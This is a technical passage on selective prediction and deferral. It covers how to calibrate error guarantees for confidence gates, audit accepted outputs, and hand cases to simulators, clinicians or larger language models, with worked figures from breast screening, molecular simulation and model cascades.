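Each test stays within its own stated error rate, but searching through three thresholds until one passes selects a bad threshold 16.7% of the time. Uddin's search can test up to 300 thresholds, and adding candidates can only increase this chance. Testing the strictest of the three first and stopping at the first failure reduces the chance to 8.6%.

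Uddin's team are right that each test is valid once the scores are known, because they trained the gate on other data. But valid individual tests don't make the whole search valid. The harm may often be small, since thresholds far above the limit rarely pass when they accept many calibration inputs. The results on the 35 data sets can't show how large the harm was, because borderline cases and small test sets could also explain the excess.

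A search that starts from the strictest threshold can stop at once, because that threshold may accept only one calibration input, and one error-free result can't support a useful limit. The designer therefore has to start with a threshold that accepts enough inputs. In an ImageNet experiment with 5,000 calibration images, *Learn then Test* dropped all thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. Jung's team and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also test from the strict end.

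Even with a sensible starting point, a few unlucky errors among the safest inputs can end the search early. *I-CALM* (2026) addresses this by starting from several points chosen in advance, a remedy *Learn then Test* also describes. With $L$ starting points, each test uses $\delta/L$ and each path stops at its first failure.

Geifman and El-Yaniv already corrected for repeated tests in 2017. Their method finds the threshold by binary search, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps for $m$ calibration inputs, and it divides $\delta$ by the number of steps. In all six of their CIFAR-10 tests, which used 99.9% confidence, the measured error was below the bound. Their proof treats each step's threshold as fixed in advance, although the threshold depends on the results of earlier steps, so the correction may be too small.

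The table compares the price of each kind of search for 300 accepted inputs without a violation and an overall $\delta$ of 0.1:

| Search | $\delta$ for each test | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | 0.1 | 0.76% |
| Five starting points | 0.02 | 1.30% |
| Binary search in nine steps | 0.011 | 1.49% |
| Free choice among 300 thresholds | 0.00033 | 2.63% |

The 0.76% figure therefore applies only if the designer fixed the threshold in advance or reached it through a valid sequence.

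### Promises on average, with high probability and for each group

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and *Learn then Test* both give a high-probability guarantee. The designer uses one calibration set to choose a threshold, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of that set, the selective risk at the threshold is within the limit.

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting that satisfies

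$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration inputs and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new input is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. If half of those sets lead to a risk of 5% and the other half to 15%, the average is 10%, but a designer with one set has an even chance of getting the worse gate.

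In one of the paper's own tests, the team set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model could miss. Over 1,000 random splits, the measured share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

The method also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter, but selective risk can rise. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that accepting another right answer lowers the risk and accepting a wrong one raises it. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong, the risk is 10%. Accepting an eleventh changes it to 9.1% if that answer is right and 18.2% if it is wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount for losses that can rise in this way.

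A designer can avoid the problem by limiting accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which never rises as the gate becomes stricter. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) warns that this share differs from selective risk. If accepted errors make up 2% of all inputs and coverage is 20%, one accepted answer in ten is wrong.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the average promise to selective risk at the price of a penalty. Among accepted answers, the probability of being right is at least

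$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of ranked inputs that the threshold moves past when the designer removes one example. With a limit of 10%, 999 calibration inputs and an average $K$ of 5, the guarantee falls from 90% to 89.1%. $K$ tends to be small when the score ranks inputs well, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds.

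None of these guarantees extends to individual groups of inputs. In the earlier example with 100 rare inputs among 100,000, the gate met a 2% limit with an overall selective risk of 1.02%, even though half of the accepted answers for rare inputs were wrong.

To give a guarantee for each group, the designer needs calibration data and a bound for that group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges the groups as a tree, for example all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. It divides $\delta$ by the number of groups so that all the bounds hold together. With a limit of 10% and $\delta = 0.1$, a single group needs at least 22 accepted inputs without a violation, and each of five groups needs at least 38.

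An input that fails the threshold for its own group can still pass the one for a broader group. Inputs that the narrower groups haven't accepted are harder than average, so the team calibrates each broader threshold only on those inputs. The formal guarantee requires separate data for each level of the tree of groups, but the team reuses the same data to keep coverage higher, which weakens the guarantee.

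On one set of multiple-choice science questions, two language models never broke the limit in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Without the difficulty levels, 11% of trials broke the limit, the same as with a single threshold. On a harder set of questions, the method sometimes accepted nothing. Salem's team also choose the loosest passing threshold from a grid of 100, so their tests within each group have the same flaw as Uddin's search.

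Groups can overlap, as when a patient is both elderly and new to the hospital. *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) gives an algorithm for two-class problems that abstains optimally within each of the overlapping groups the designer lists in advance.

| Method | What it limits | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | selective risk | high probability |
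| *Learn then Test* | any chosen risk, including selective risk | high probability |
| *Conformal Risk Control* | expected loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter | average over calibration sets |
| Angelopoulos | selective risk, with a penalty | average over calibration sets |
| Salem and colleagues | selective risk in each listed group | high probability, if the search is corrected |
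| Uddin and colleagues | share of accepted inputs above the tolerance | high probability, if the search is corrected |

### When the promise no longer applies

All these methods assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose 90% of accepted inputs are easy, with a violation rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 11%. The overall rate is 2%. If hard inputs grow to half of those accepted, the overall rate rises to 6%, even though the predictor and the gate haven't changed. In tests by Salem's team, a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups changed.

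If the designer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration inputs that have become more common. Uddin's team suggest this but note that the weights are uncertain because someone has to estimate them. Weighting can't help if the right answers to the same inputs have changed, for example because a factory now uses a different material.

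Retraining the predictor also invalidates the guarantee, because the calibration errors were measured on the old version. The new predictor may be better on average but worse on some of the inputs that the gate accepts. If the developers have stored the calibration inputs with their reference answers, they can run the new predictor on them and choose a new threshold without more reference calls, as long as those inputs were kept out of the retraining data. If they compare many new versions on the same calibration set and keep the one that looks best, they bring back the problem of multiple tests.

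### No labels for accepted inputs

A system that calls the reference only on deferred inputs never measures the predictor's errors on accepted ones. Suppose it receives 100,000 inputs and defers 20,000. The log contains reference answers only for those 20,000, and the predictor was wrong on 10% of them. The log would be the same whether the selective risk on the other 80,000 was 1% or 5%.

As with Proxima's controller, the errors on deferred inputs give a cautious estimate of the errors on accepted inputs only if the accepted inputs are safer. The deferral rate doesn't show how large those errors are either, because it depends on the scores and not on the errors.

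Developers can't build a calibration set from the log of deferred inputs. The log contains no examples below the current deferral threshold, so they can't use it to calibrate any threshold that accepts inputs in that range.

### Random audits

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the accepted inputs. The violation rate in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the rate among all accepted inputs, and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. Auditing 1% of the 80,000 accepted inputs takes 800 calls to the reference. If eight of those inputs are violations, the observed rate is 1% and the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 1.6%.

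These calls raise the share of inputs sent to the reference from 20% to 20.8%. If the predictor takes no time, the maximum speed-up falls from 5× to 4.8×.

The audit has to sample accepted answers at random. Checking only the answers that users complain about misses errors they can't see, and checking only low-confidence answers misses confident mistakes. The audit also has to measure the same kind of error that the limit applies to. For Uddin's label, this requires the true answer as well as a reference call.

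It helps to choose audit inputs before the gate decides. Operators can mark a random 1% of all traffic and get reference answers for every marked input, which gives them a new calibration set with accepted and deferred inputs in their natural proportions. The marked inputs that the gate defers need no extra reference call.

Repeated audits need a stricter confidence level. If an operator calculates a separate 90% bound every month, the chance that at least one of the twelve bounds in a year is too low can reach 72%. With 99% bounds, it is at most about 11%.

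### Stratified audits

Random audits are a poor way to check a rare group. If the group makes up 0.1% of accepted traffic, an audit that is to include 300 of its inputs needs about

$$\frac{300}{0.001} = 300{,}000$$

random draws. An audit of 300 random inputs has a 74% chance of containing no member of the group at all.

The gate can make the group even rarer among accepted inputs. In the earlier example, 0.1% of all inputs were rare, but the gate deferred 60% of them, so they made up only 0.042% of accepted inputs. Finding 300 of them would take about 712,000 random draws from the accepted inputs.

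A stratified audit divides accepted inputs into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. If the system can recognize the rare group without calling the reference, auditing 300 randomly sampled inputs from that group takes only 300 reference calls. If the audit finds no violations, the same 0.76% bound applies to that group.

Stratification reduces the number of reference calls but not the amount of traffic needed. The system with 100,000 inputs accepted only 40 rare ones. Auditing all 40 would reveal every error among them, but even if there were none, the 90% upper bound on the error rate for future accepted rare inputs would be 5.6%.

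Because a stratified audit deliberately includes too many rare inputs, the operators have to weight the results when they calculate the overall risk:

$$\hat R = \sum_h w_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h},$$

where $w_h$ is the share of accepted traffic in group $h$, and $k_h$ and $n_h$ are the violations and audits in that group. Suppose an audit over a longer period finds 150 violations in 300 rare inputs and 10 in 1,000 common ones. Simply adding them up gives a rate of 12.3%. With the correct weights it is 1.02%, while the rate for the rare group alone is 50%.

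When membership in a group depends on the true answer, operators can sample a broader group that contains it. For example, to check patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube, a hospital can audit more of the patients without a tube. Operators can also sample separately from different ranges of the gate's score so that the audit includes enough of the most confident answers.

Stratified audits cover only the groups someone has thought of, so part of the budget should still go to random draws from all accepted inputs. Inputs found by an optimiser or an attacker need a separate audit, because random draws from ordinary traffic may never include them.

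## Handing cases over to a simulator, a larger model or a person

A gate can defer the inputs on which the predictor is unreliable and still produce a bad system, because the switch can cause errors and the reference may do no better on those inputs. In a simulation, switching can change the forces suddenly and disturb the run. A doctor may be less accurate than the predictor on the cases the gate defers, and a larger language model may repeat the smaller one's mistakes.

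### Switching gradually in a simulation

In the silicon simulation, abrupt switching kept the density within 0.11% of the DFT result but made the volume oscillate with a period of about 10 femtoseconds, or ten time steps. The simulation controls pressure with a virtual piston that has momentum, so a sudden jump in the forces can affect the volume for many steps. Tynes and colleagues saw no oscillations with a different pressure-control method, perhaps because it sets volume changes from the current pressure alone.

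The density also hid a larger error. In runs at 1,573 kelvin and a fixed volume, the team counted how often an atom hopped into the empty site in the crystal:

| Source of the forces | Hops per picosecond |
|---|---|
| DFT at every step | 2.68 |
| Abrupt switching | 5.06 |
| Gradual switching | 2.80 |

Abrupt switching nearly doubled the hop rate, even though the controller met its force-error target. The team found the problem only by comparing the result with a full DFT run, which many users don't have the compute to do.

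Their remedy, Proxima+Blend, mixes the two sources of force over several steps. With $f$ for the predictor and $r$ for the reference, the force at step $t$ is

$$\hat y_t = \lambda_t f(x_t) + (1-\lambda_t)\,r(x_t).$$

A counter $i$ determines the weight $\lambda_t$:

1. If the score is below the threshold, the program raises $i$ by 1. Otherwise it lowers $i$ by 1.
2. It keeps $i$ between 0 and a chosen number $n$.
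3. It sets $\lambda_t = \tfrac12\left(1-\cos(\pi i/n)\right)$.
4. If $i = n$, it uses the predictor alone. Otherwise it runs the reference and mixes the two answers.

These steps follow the paper's pseudocode. The paper's written description reverses the threshold test, and its printed formula for the weight lacks the factor ½, so $\lambda_t$ would reach 2.

Gradual switching removed the volume oscillations and still ran about 1.5 times as fast as DFT alone, only slightly slower than abrupt switching. The extra computing time depends on how often the gate switches between accepting and deferring. If it switches at every step, the counter never reaches $n$ (for $n$ above 1), so the program runs the reference every time.

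Blending also delays the protection that the gate provides. With $n = 4$ and the predictor fully in use, the weights after a run of deferrals are:

| Deferrals in a row | Predictor's weight | Reference's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

At the first deferral, the program runs the reference but still takes 85% of the force from the predictor. That does little harm when errors build up slowly, but it would be a poor choice for the climate emulator described earlier. The emulator's worst single error was −46.1 K/day, and about −39 K/day of it would remain. A designer can add a second, higher threshold above which the program immediately uses the reference alone, though this causes an occasional jump. The designer can also base the weight on the predicted error instead of a counter, as the ICON modellers did.

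### Deferring a step, a region or a whole run

Deferring a whole run avoids switching between the predictor and the reference partway through. Lakshmanan and Chopra did this with their fluid and reaction solvers. The gate then needs a score for the whole run. If it instead flagged 2% of steps at random and deferred any run with a flagged step, it would defer 87% of 100-step runs.

Deferring only a region saves the most computation when the difficult part is small. In the climate model, the radiation routine treats each column of air separately, so the program could run the original routine for one column in a thousand and use the emulator for the rest. Atoms are harder to separate because the forces on each one depend on its neighbours. Forces can jump at the border between the accurate and approximate regions, much as they jump in time when the simulation switches methods. Established methods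 that combine quantum and classical mechanics therefore blend the two kinds of forces across the border.

Tynes and colleagues also describe early "learn on the fly" simulations, which identified the regions that needed quantum accuracy and fitted a fast model there during the run. These simulations never used the quantum forces to move the atoms directly. After updating the fast model, they repeated the surrounding steps with the new version or a mixture of the new and old ones. This avoids a jump but means computing some steps twice, and it works only if nobody has acted on the earlier result.

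### Learning to defer

When the reference is a person, the gate has to account for that person's mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the gate on the loss of the whole system. Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the gate accepts input $x$ and 0 when it defers, let $M$ be the expert's answer, and let $c$ be the cost of asking. The loss is

$$L = E\big[g(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y) + (1-g(X))\,(\ell(M,Y)+c)\big].$$

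If the expert's expected loss is the same on every input, learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty, so it matters only when the expert is better at some inputs than at others. The expert may also know things the predictor doesn't, such as a patient's history.

For right and wrong answers, and with no cost of asking, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best gate defers when

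$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x) \le P(M=Y\mid x).$$

The left side is the chance that the best possible classifier is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. This is Chow's rule with the expert's error included.

Madras and colleagues use the example of melanoma without pigment, a skin cancer that a classifier may find hard to detect and a doctor even harder. Here is a version with invented numbers for 10,000 skin lesions, where the doctor must be at least 2 percentage points more accurate to be worth asking:

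| Lesion | Number | Predictor right | Doctor right | Gate that defers below 80% confidence | Best gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical | 8,000 | 95% | 96% | accept | accept |
| unusual, pigmented | 1,500 | 75% | 92% | defer | defer |
| unusual, no pigment | 500 | 65% | 50% | defer | accept |

The confidence gate defers 2,000 lesions to the doctor, and the system makes 770 errors. The best gate defers 1,500, and the system makes 695. It does not defer the 500 lesions that are hardest for the predictor, because the doctor would make 250 errors on them, compared with the predictor's 175. That 35% error rate may still be unacceptable, in which case the patient needs a biopsy or a specialist, and the designer should add one of these as another reference.

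Training a network directly on the system's loss is difficult, because a right-or-wrong loss jumps instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag add one output for deferral to an ordinary classifier. If $q$ stands for the network's output shares, which sum to 1, the training loss on an example with true answer $y$ and expert answer $m$ is

$$-\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

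The second term counts only when the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible network, each class receives a share of $P(Y=y\mid x)/(1+e)$ and deferral receives $e/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the expert's chance of being right. For a lesion without pigment, the two classes receive 0.65/1.5 = 0.43 and 0.35/1.5 = 0.23, and deferral receives 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. One of the classes has the largest share, so the gate accepts the prediction.

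Training the predictor and the gate together can also change what the predictor learns. Suppose 60% of inputs belong to group A, on which the expert is always right, and 40% to group B, on which the expert does badly. A simple model trained on everything is 75% accurate on both groups. A model that concentrates on group B is 95% accurate there but only 55% accurate on group A. If the expert handles group A, the system is 90% accurate with the first model and 98% accurate with the second. But when the expert is unavailable, the second model is 71% accurate overall, compared with 75% for the first.

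The proof that this loss leads to the best gate assumes an unrestricted choice of models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that losses of this family have no such guarantee when the choice is restricted. Even if the chosen type of model could produce a perfect predictor and gate, training with such a loss may not find them.

All these methods need the expert's answers on a sample of training inputs, including inputs that the gate will later accept. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people. They tested their method with simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain.

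### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model they have bought. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built a gate called CoDoC that uses only the model's confidence score (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; journal version 2023).

CoDoC learns from past cases that include the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right about patients with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinicians wherever they do better, given the chosen balance between missed disease and false alarms. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped with fewer than about 1,000 cases but made almost no difference with large sets.

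The table gives sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system finds), then specificity (the share of people without the disease that the system clears).

| Test | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK breast screening, tuned for sensitivity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| UK breast screening, tuned for specificity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
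| US breast screening, second model | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, first manufacturer | 89.4% / 62.4% | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |

The UK test used the records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In UK screening, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When tuned for specificity, CoDoC needed 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1. The paper reports a 25% drop in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

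The version tuned for sensitivity found about 14 more cancers but caused about 250 more false alarms. The paper calls this version's specificity "non-inferior", with a margin of five percentage points, which in this group would allow more than 1,200 extra false alarms. The US result rests on a test set with about 30 cancers, so the 10-point gap in sensitivity between the clinicians and the model corresponds to about three women.

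For tuberculosis, the team used chest X-rays from Bangladesh and models from five manufacturers. CoDoC improved on three of the five. To test whether a better gate could have helped the other two, the team allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and tuned them on the test cases. This brought almost no improvement, even though such tuning favours the gate. A hospital can run the same check on held-out cases to find out whether a confidence gate is worth building.

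CoDoC treats all cases with the same score alike, so it would defer both kinds of unusual lesion in the melanoma example if the model gave them the same score, even though the doctor is good at only one. The study also took the clinicians' decisions from past records, so it didn't test how they would behave when reading only deferred cases.

### Newer evidence from breast screening

Verboom and colleagues (2025) also used past cases. When the model's prediction was certain, their system used it to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. It sent the remaining examinations to two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports a sample of 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 15,522 women. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. The system found 6.6 cancers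 and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, rates that Healthcare in Europe describes as similar to those of double reading.

Prospective trials are stronger evidence because they run the system on new patients. In Spain, between 2022 and 2024, Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with a strategy in which a model removed low-risk examinations and supported the radiologists on the rest. They applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women. The model-based strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. It also raised cancer detection by 15% and recalls by nearly as much, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

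The gate can't reveal extra cancers by leaving examinations unread, so the higher detection rate must come from how radiologists read the remaining examinations with the model's support. Synapse Social reports that detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women with ordinary digital mammograms but was stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

The Swedish MASAI trial kept a human reader for every mammogram, so it didn't test leaving any unread. It randomly assigned over 100,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-assisted reading, in which low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (Scimex, *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*). The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial*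 (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-assisted reading and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This supports the claim that AI-assisted reading is no worse than double reading but doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

A Norwegian study shows what such a gate might miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examined the effect of having a model declare the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores negative. This group contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. The gate would have added the 107 to the missed cancers. Sending the 625 examinations to the radiologists, who had already cleared them at screening, would not have helped.

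Results from past data may not carry over to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a model that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The team then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset the threshold because the inputs had shifted.

### When the experts have limited time

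Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 scans a day, the gate defers 5% of them on average, and the radiologists can read 60 deferred scans a day. If deferrals are independent, they will exceed 60 on about one day in 15. In practice, deferrals often cluster, for example when a scanner develops a fault.

One response to a growing backlog is to raise the penalty for each call. In the earlier example for Chow's rule, raising it from 5 to 15 moves the threshold from 6% to 16%, so the predictor accepts more inputs. Any guarantee calibrated for the stricter threshold then no longer holds, so if the error limit is firm, the extra cases have to wait.

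With several experts, the most skilled one shouldn't automatically get the hardest case. Suppose a senior and a junior doctor can each read one more scan:

| | Predictor right | Junior right | Senior right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Scan 2 | 70% | 72% | 90% |

If the senior doctor reads scan 1, where the predictor is least reliable, the average number of right answers is 1.67. The average rises to 1.80 if the senior doctor reads scan 2 instead, because the junior doctor is almost as good as the senior on scan 1. The gate therefore has to choose all the assignments together.

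A gate trained on several doctors' pooled decisions has a similar weakness. If the predictor is right on 85% of some kind of scan and the doctors average 88%, the gate defers. Deferring helps if the doctor on duty is right on 95% of those scans, but does harm if that doctor is right on only 81%. CoDoC improved sensitivity or specificity for every reader it hadn't seen in training, so pooling can work when skills are fairly even. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* mentions methods for deferring to a population of experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change over time.

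### What the expert knows about the deferral

*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, distinguishes deferral from human oversight. In oversight, a person sees each prediction and accepts or rejects it, while in deferral the person normally decides independently. The difference disappears if the expert is shown the predictor's answer along with the deferred case, because they may then follow a prediction that the gate has just flagged as unreliable.

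Even an expert who is told only that the gate deferred a case learns something about it. In the Norwegian data, about 8 in 1,000 examinations involved a screen-detected or interval cancer. Among the 30% with the highest scores, the figure was about 23 in 1,000. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to recall more women, which would find more cancers and cause more false alarms. Without being told, a radiologist may still notice the higher cancer rate after a few weeks. In both cases, accuracy measured on the ordinary mix of patients may be a poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases. The designer should measure the expert's accuracy again on deferred cases once the gate is running, and update the gate's estimate of the expert's error.

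The instructions given to readers also matter. In the UK study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the two regular readers and the arbitrator couldn't see the model's output. If they cleared a woman whom the model had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. The senior readers saw the regions the model had marked and were told to recall women even for subtle changes. The model, the marks, the additional readers and the lower threshold for recall therefore all contributed to the extra cancers found this way. To measure the effect of the message alone, a hospital would have to randomly assign readers to see the same deferred cases with or without it.

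### Cascades and routers for language models

A router chooses a language model before any model has answered. A cascade starts with the smallest model and moves to a larger one if the gate rejects the answer. If model $k$ costs $c_k$ per question and passes on a share $d_k$ of the questions it receives, a cascade of three models costs on average

$$c_1 + d_1 c_2 + d_1 d_2 c_3.$$

If three models cost 1, 5 and 25 per case, and the first two defer 40% and 30% of the cases they receive, the average cost is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, about a quarter of the cost of always using the largest model. If both deferral rates were 90%, the average would be 25.75, slightly more than using the largest model alone. Pangu-ACE had the same problem with response time because it passed on most of its requests.

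Handing a long conversation to a larger model takes extra computation because that model has to process everything written so far before it can reply, even if the new question is short. A system that switches back and forth may have to do this repeatedly, so staying with the larger model for the rest of the conversation can take less computation.

Some questions are too hard for every model in the cascade. With early abstention, the system returns "don't know" at the first stage instead of making further calls that are unlikely to help. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 5 for calling the large model and 20 for abstaining. If the large model is called and then abstains, the total penalty is 25, compared with 20 for abstaining at the first stage.

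| Question | Small model wrong | Large model wrong | Answer now | Call the large model | Abstain now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 5% | 3% | **5** | 8 | 20 |
| hard for the small model | 60% | 5% | 60 | **10** | 20 |
| hard for both | 70% | 60% | 70 | 25 | **20** |

The large model would also abstain on the last question, so calling it only adds 5 to the cost. The gate needs to estimate the large model's chance of success before calling it. The small model's confidence is not enough, because it is low for both hard questions.

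### Errors that both models make

The gain from a cascade depends on how often the large model is right when the small one is wrong, which its overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose the small model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the large model gets 100 wrong:

| Overlap of the errors | Both wrong | Only the small model wrong | Only the large model wrong | Accuracy with a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
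| independent | 20 | 180 | 80 | 98% |
| partly shared | 70 | 130 | 30 | 93% |
| small model wrong whenever the large one is | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

Even a perfect gate can't correct an answer that both models get wrong. With independent errors, the cascade could be much more accurate than the large model. In the last row, it can at best match the large model's 90% accuracy, so the only benefit is fewer calls to the large model. Overlapping errors also waste calls. If a gate defers exactly the small model's 200 errors, 20 of those calls are useless in the first row and 100 in the last.

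Overlap does make unnecessary calls less harmful. In the first row, a call would replace a right answer with a wrong one on 80 questions. In the last row there are no such questions, so even a poor gate can't make the answers worse by deferring.

The small and large models are likely to make overlapping errors if they come from the same family, if they learned from similar data, or if one learned from the other's answers. Questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary information also affect both models. If the large model reads the small one's draft before answering, it may copy a mistake it would otherwise have avoided.

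Shared errors also distort audits that treat the large model's answers as correct. In the middle row, suppose the two models give the same wrong answer to all 70 questions they both miss. An audit of all 1,000 answers would find 160 disagreements, but it would miss 70 of the small model's 200 errors and count 30 of its right answers as wrong. The semantic cache that repeated its language model's mistakes had the same problem.

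Developers can measure how many errors a small model shares with a reference model by running both on the same calibration questions with known answers. A slightly less accurate reference may be the better choice. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, one reference gets 100 wrong and shares 70 of those errors with the small model, while another gets 120 wrong but shares only 30. A perfect gate, which defers only the questions the small model gets wrong, would reach 93% accuracy with the first reference and 97% with the second. But the second is also wrong on 90 questions that the small model gets right, compared with 30 for the first, so its advantage depends on a gate that rarely defers those questions.

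## Retraining on deferred cases

If the developers never train the predictor on the reference's answers to deferred inputs, the system will keep deferring the same kind of input. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that produces 4,000 scans a month, and the gate defers half of them because they differ too much from the training data. Without retraining, radiologists read 2,000 extra scans every month. If retraining on 500 labelled scans is enough for the classifier to handle the new scanner's images, most of the later readings are avoidable.

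The gate is still needed after retraining. Ambiguous inputs stay ambiguous however many the predictor has trained on, new kinds of input keep arriving, and the retrained predictor may have new weaknesses. The gate also selects which inputs get labels, so removing it would cut off the supply of new training examples.

### Learning during a simulation

Choosing which inputs to label according to how useful they should be for training is called active learning. Programs that simulate atoms often do this during the run. Henkes, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *aims-PAX*, describe a system that builds a force field, meaning a model that predicts the forces on atoms, in five steps:

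1. A general-purpose force field, which doesn't have to be accurate, generates plausible arrangements of the atoms. DFT calculates the correct forces for a small number of them.
2. The program trains four networks on different parts of this starting set.
3. Several simulations run in parallel, using the networks to compute the forces.
4. The program measures how much the four networks disagree about each atom. The largest disagreement is the score for the whole arrangement.
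5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program runs DFT, adds the result to the data of all four networks, and briefly trains them again. The other simulations can continue in the meantime.

The threshold moves with the scores. If $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ are recent scores, up to 400 of them by default, it is

$$T = \frac{1+c}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_n,$$

where a negative $c$ makes the gate stricter. The average falls as the networks improve, so some arrangements always exceed it. This keeps new training data coming in without anyone having to choose a threshold for each material, but it doesn't limit the error on accepted inputs.

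The team tested the system on a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, with 100 atoms. An earlier benchmark had used 100,000 DFT calculations to produce a training set of 4,000 arrangements. The new system needed 1,000 calculations for a training set of 500, because the team calculated each arrangement a second time with a more accurate version of DFT. That is a hundredfold reduction, although the paper claims up to a thousandfold in places. The count leaves out 500 validation arrangements. In simulations with the final network, the angles along the peptide's backbone had nearly the same distribution as in the benchmark, with small differences at its tail.

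The training simulations ran at 500 kelvin. The team then ran the finished networks without a gate and stopped a simulation if any bond stretched beyond 2 ångströms. All 60 runs at 300 kelvin were stable, as were 59 of 60 at 500 kelvin. At 700 kelvin, 16 of 60 failed according to the paper's table, or 20 according to its text. A gate would still have been useful at 700 kelvin, where the simulations reached arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training data.

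Retraining can also make the gate's score less reliable. Henkes and colleagues ran DFT every 50 steps regardless of the score, so they could compare the four networks' disagreement with the actual error on unflagged inputs as well as flagged ones. In the first 3,000 steps, the correlation was above 0.5 in all three simulations. It then declined until step 9,000 and became negative in one of them, probably because the networks had by then trained on much the same data and begun to make the same mistakes.

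### The break-even rule

Retraining pays for itself if it avoids more reference calls than it costs. Let $M$ be the number of inputs the new predictor will handle, $d_0$ and $d_1$ the deferral rates before and after retraining, and $C$ the cost of retraining, measured in reference calls. The condition is

$$M\,(d_0-d_1) > C.$$

If retraining costs as much as 2,000 calls to the slow reference and lowers the deferral rate by 2 percentage points, the new predictor has to handle more than 2,000/0.02 = 100,000 inputs before retraining saves money. A system with 10,000 inputs a month would need ten months to recover the cost. If the inputs change before then, or the developers replace the predictor again, the retraining loses money.

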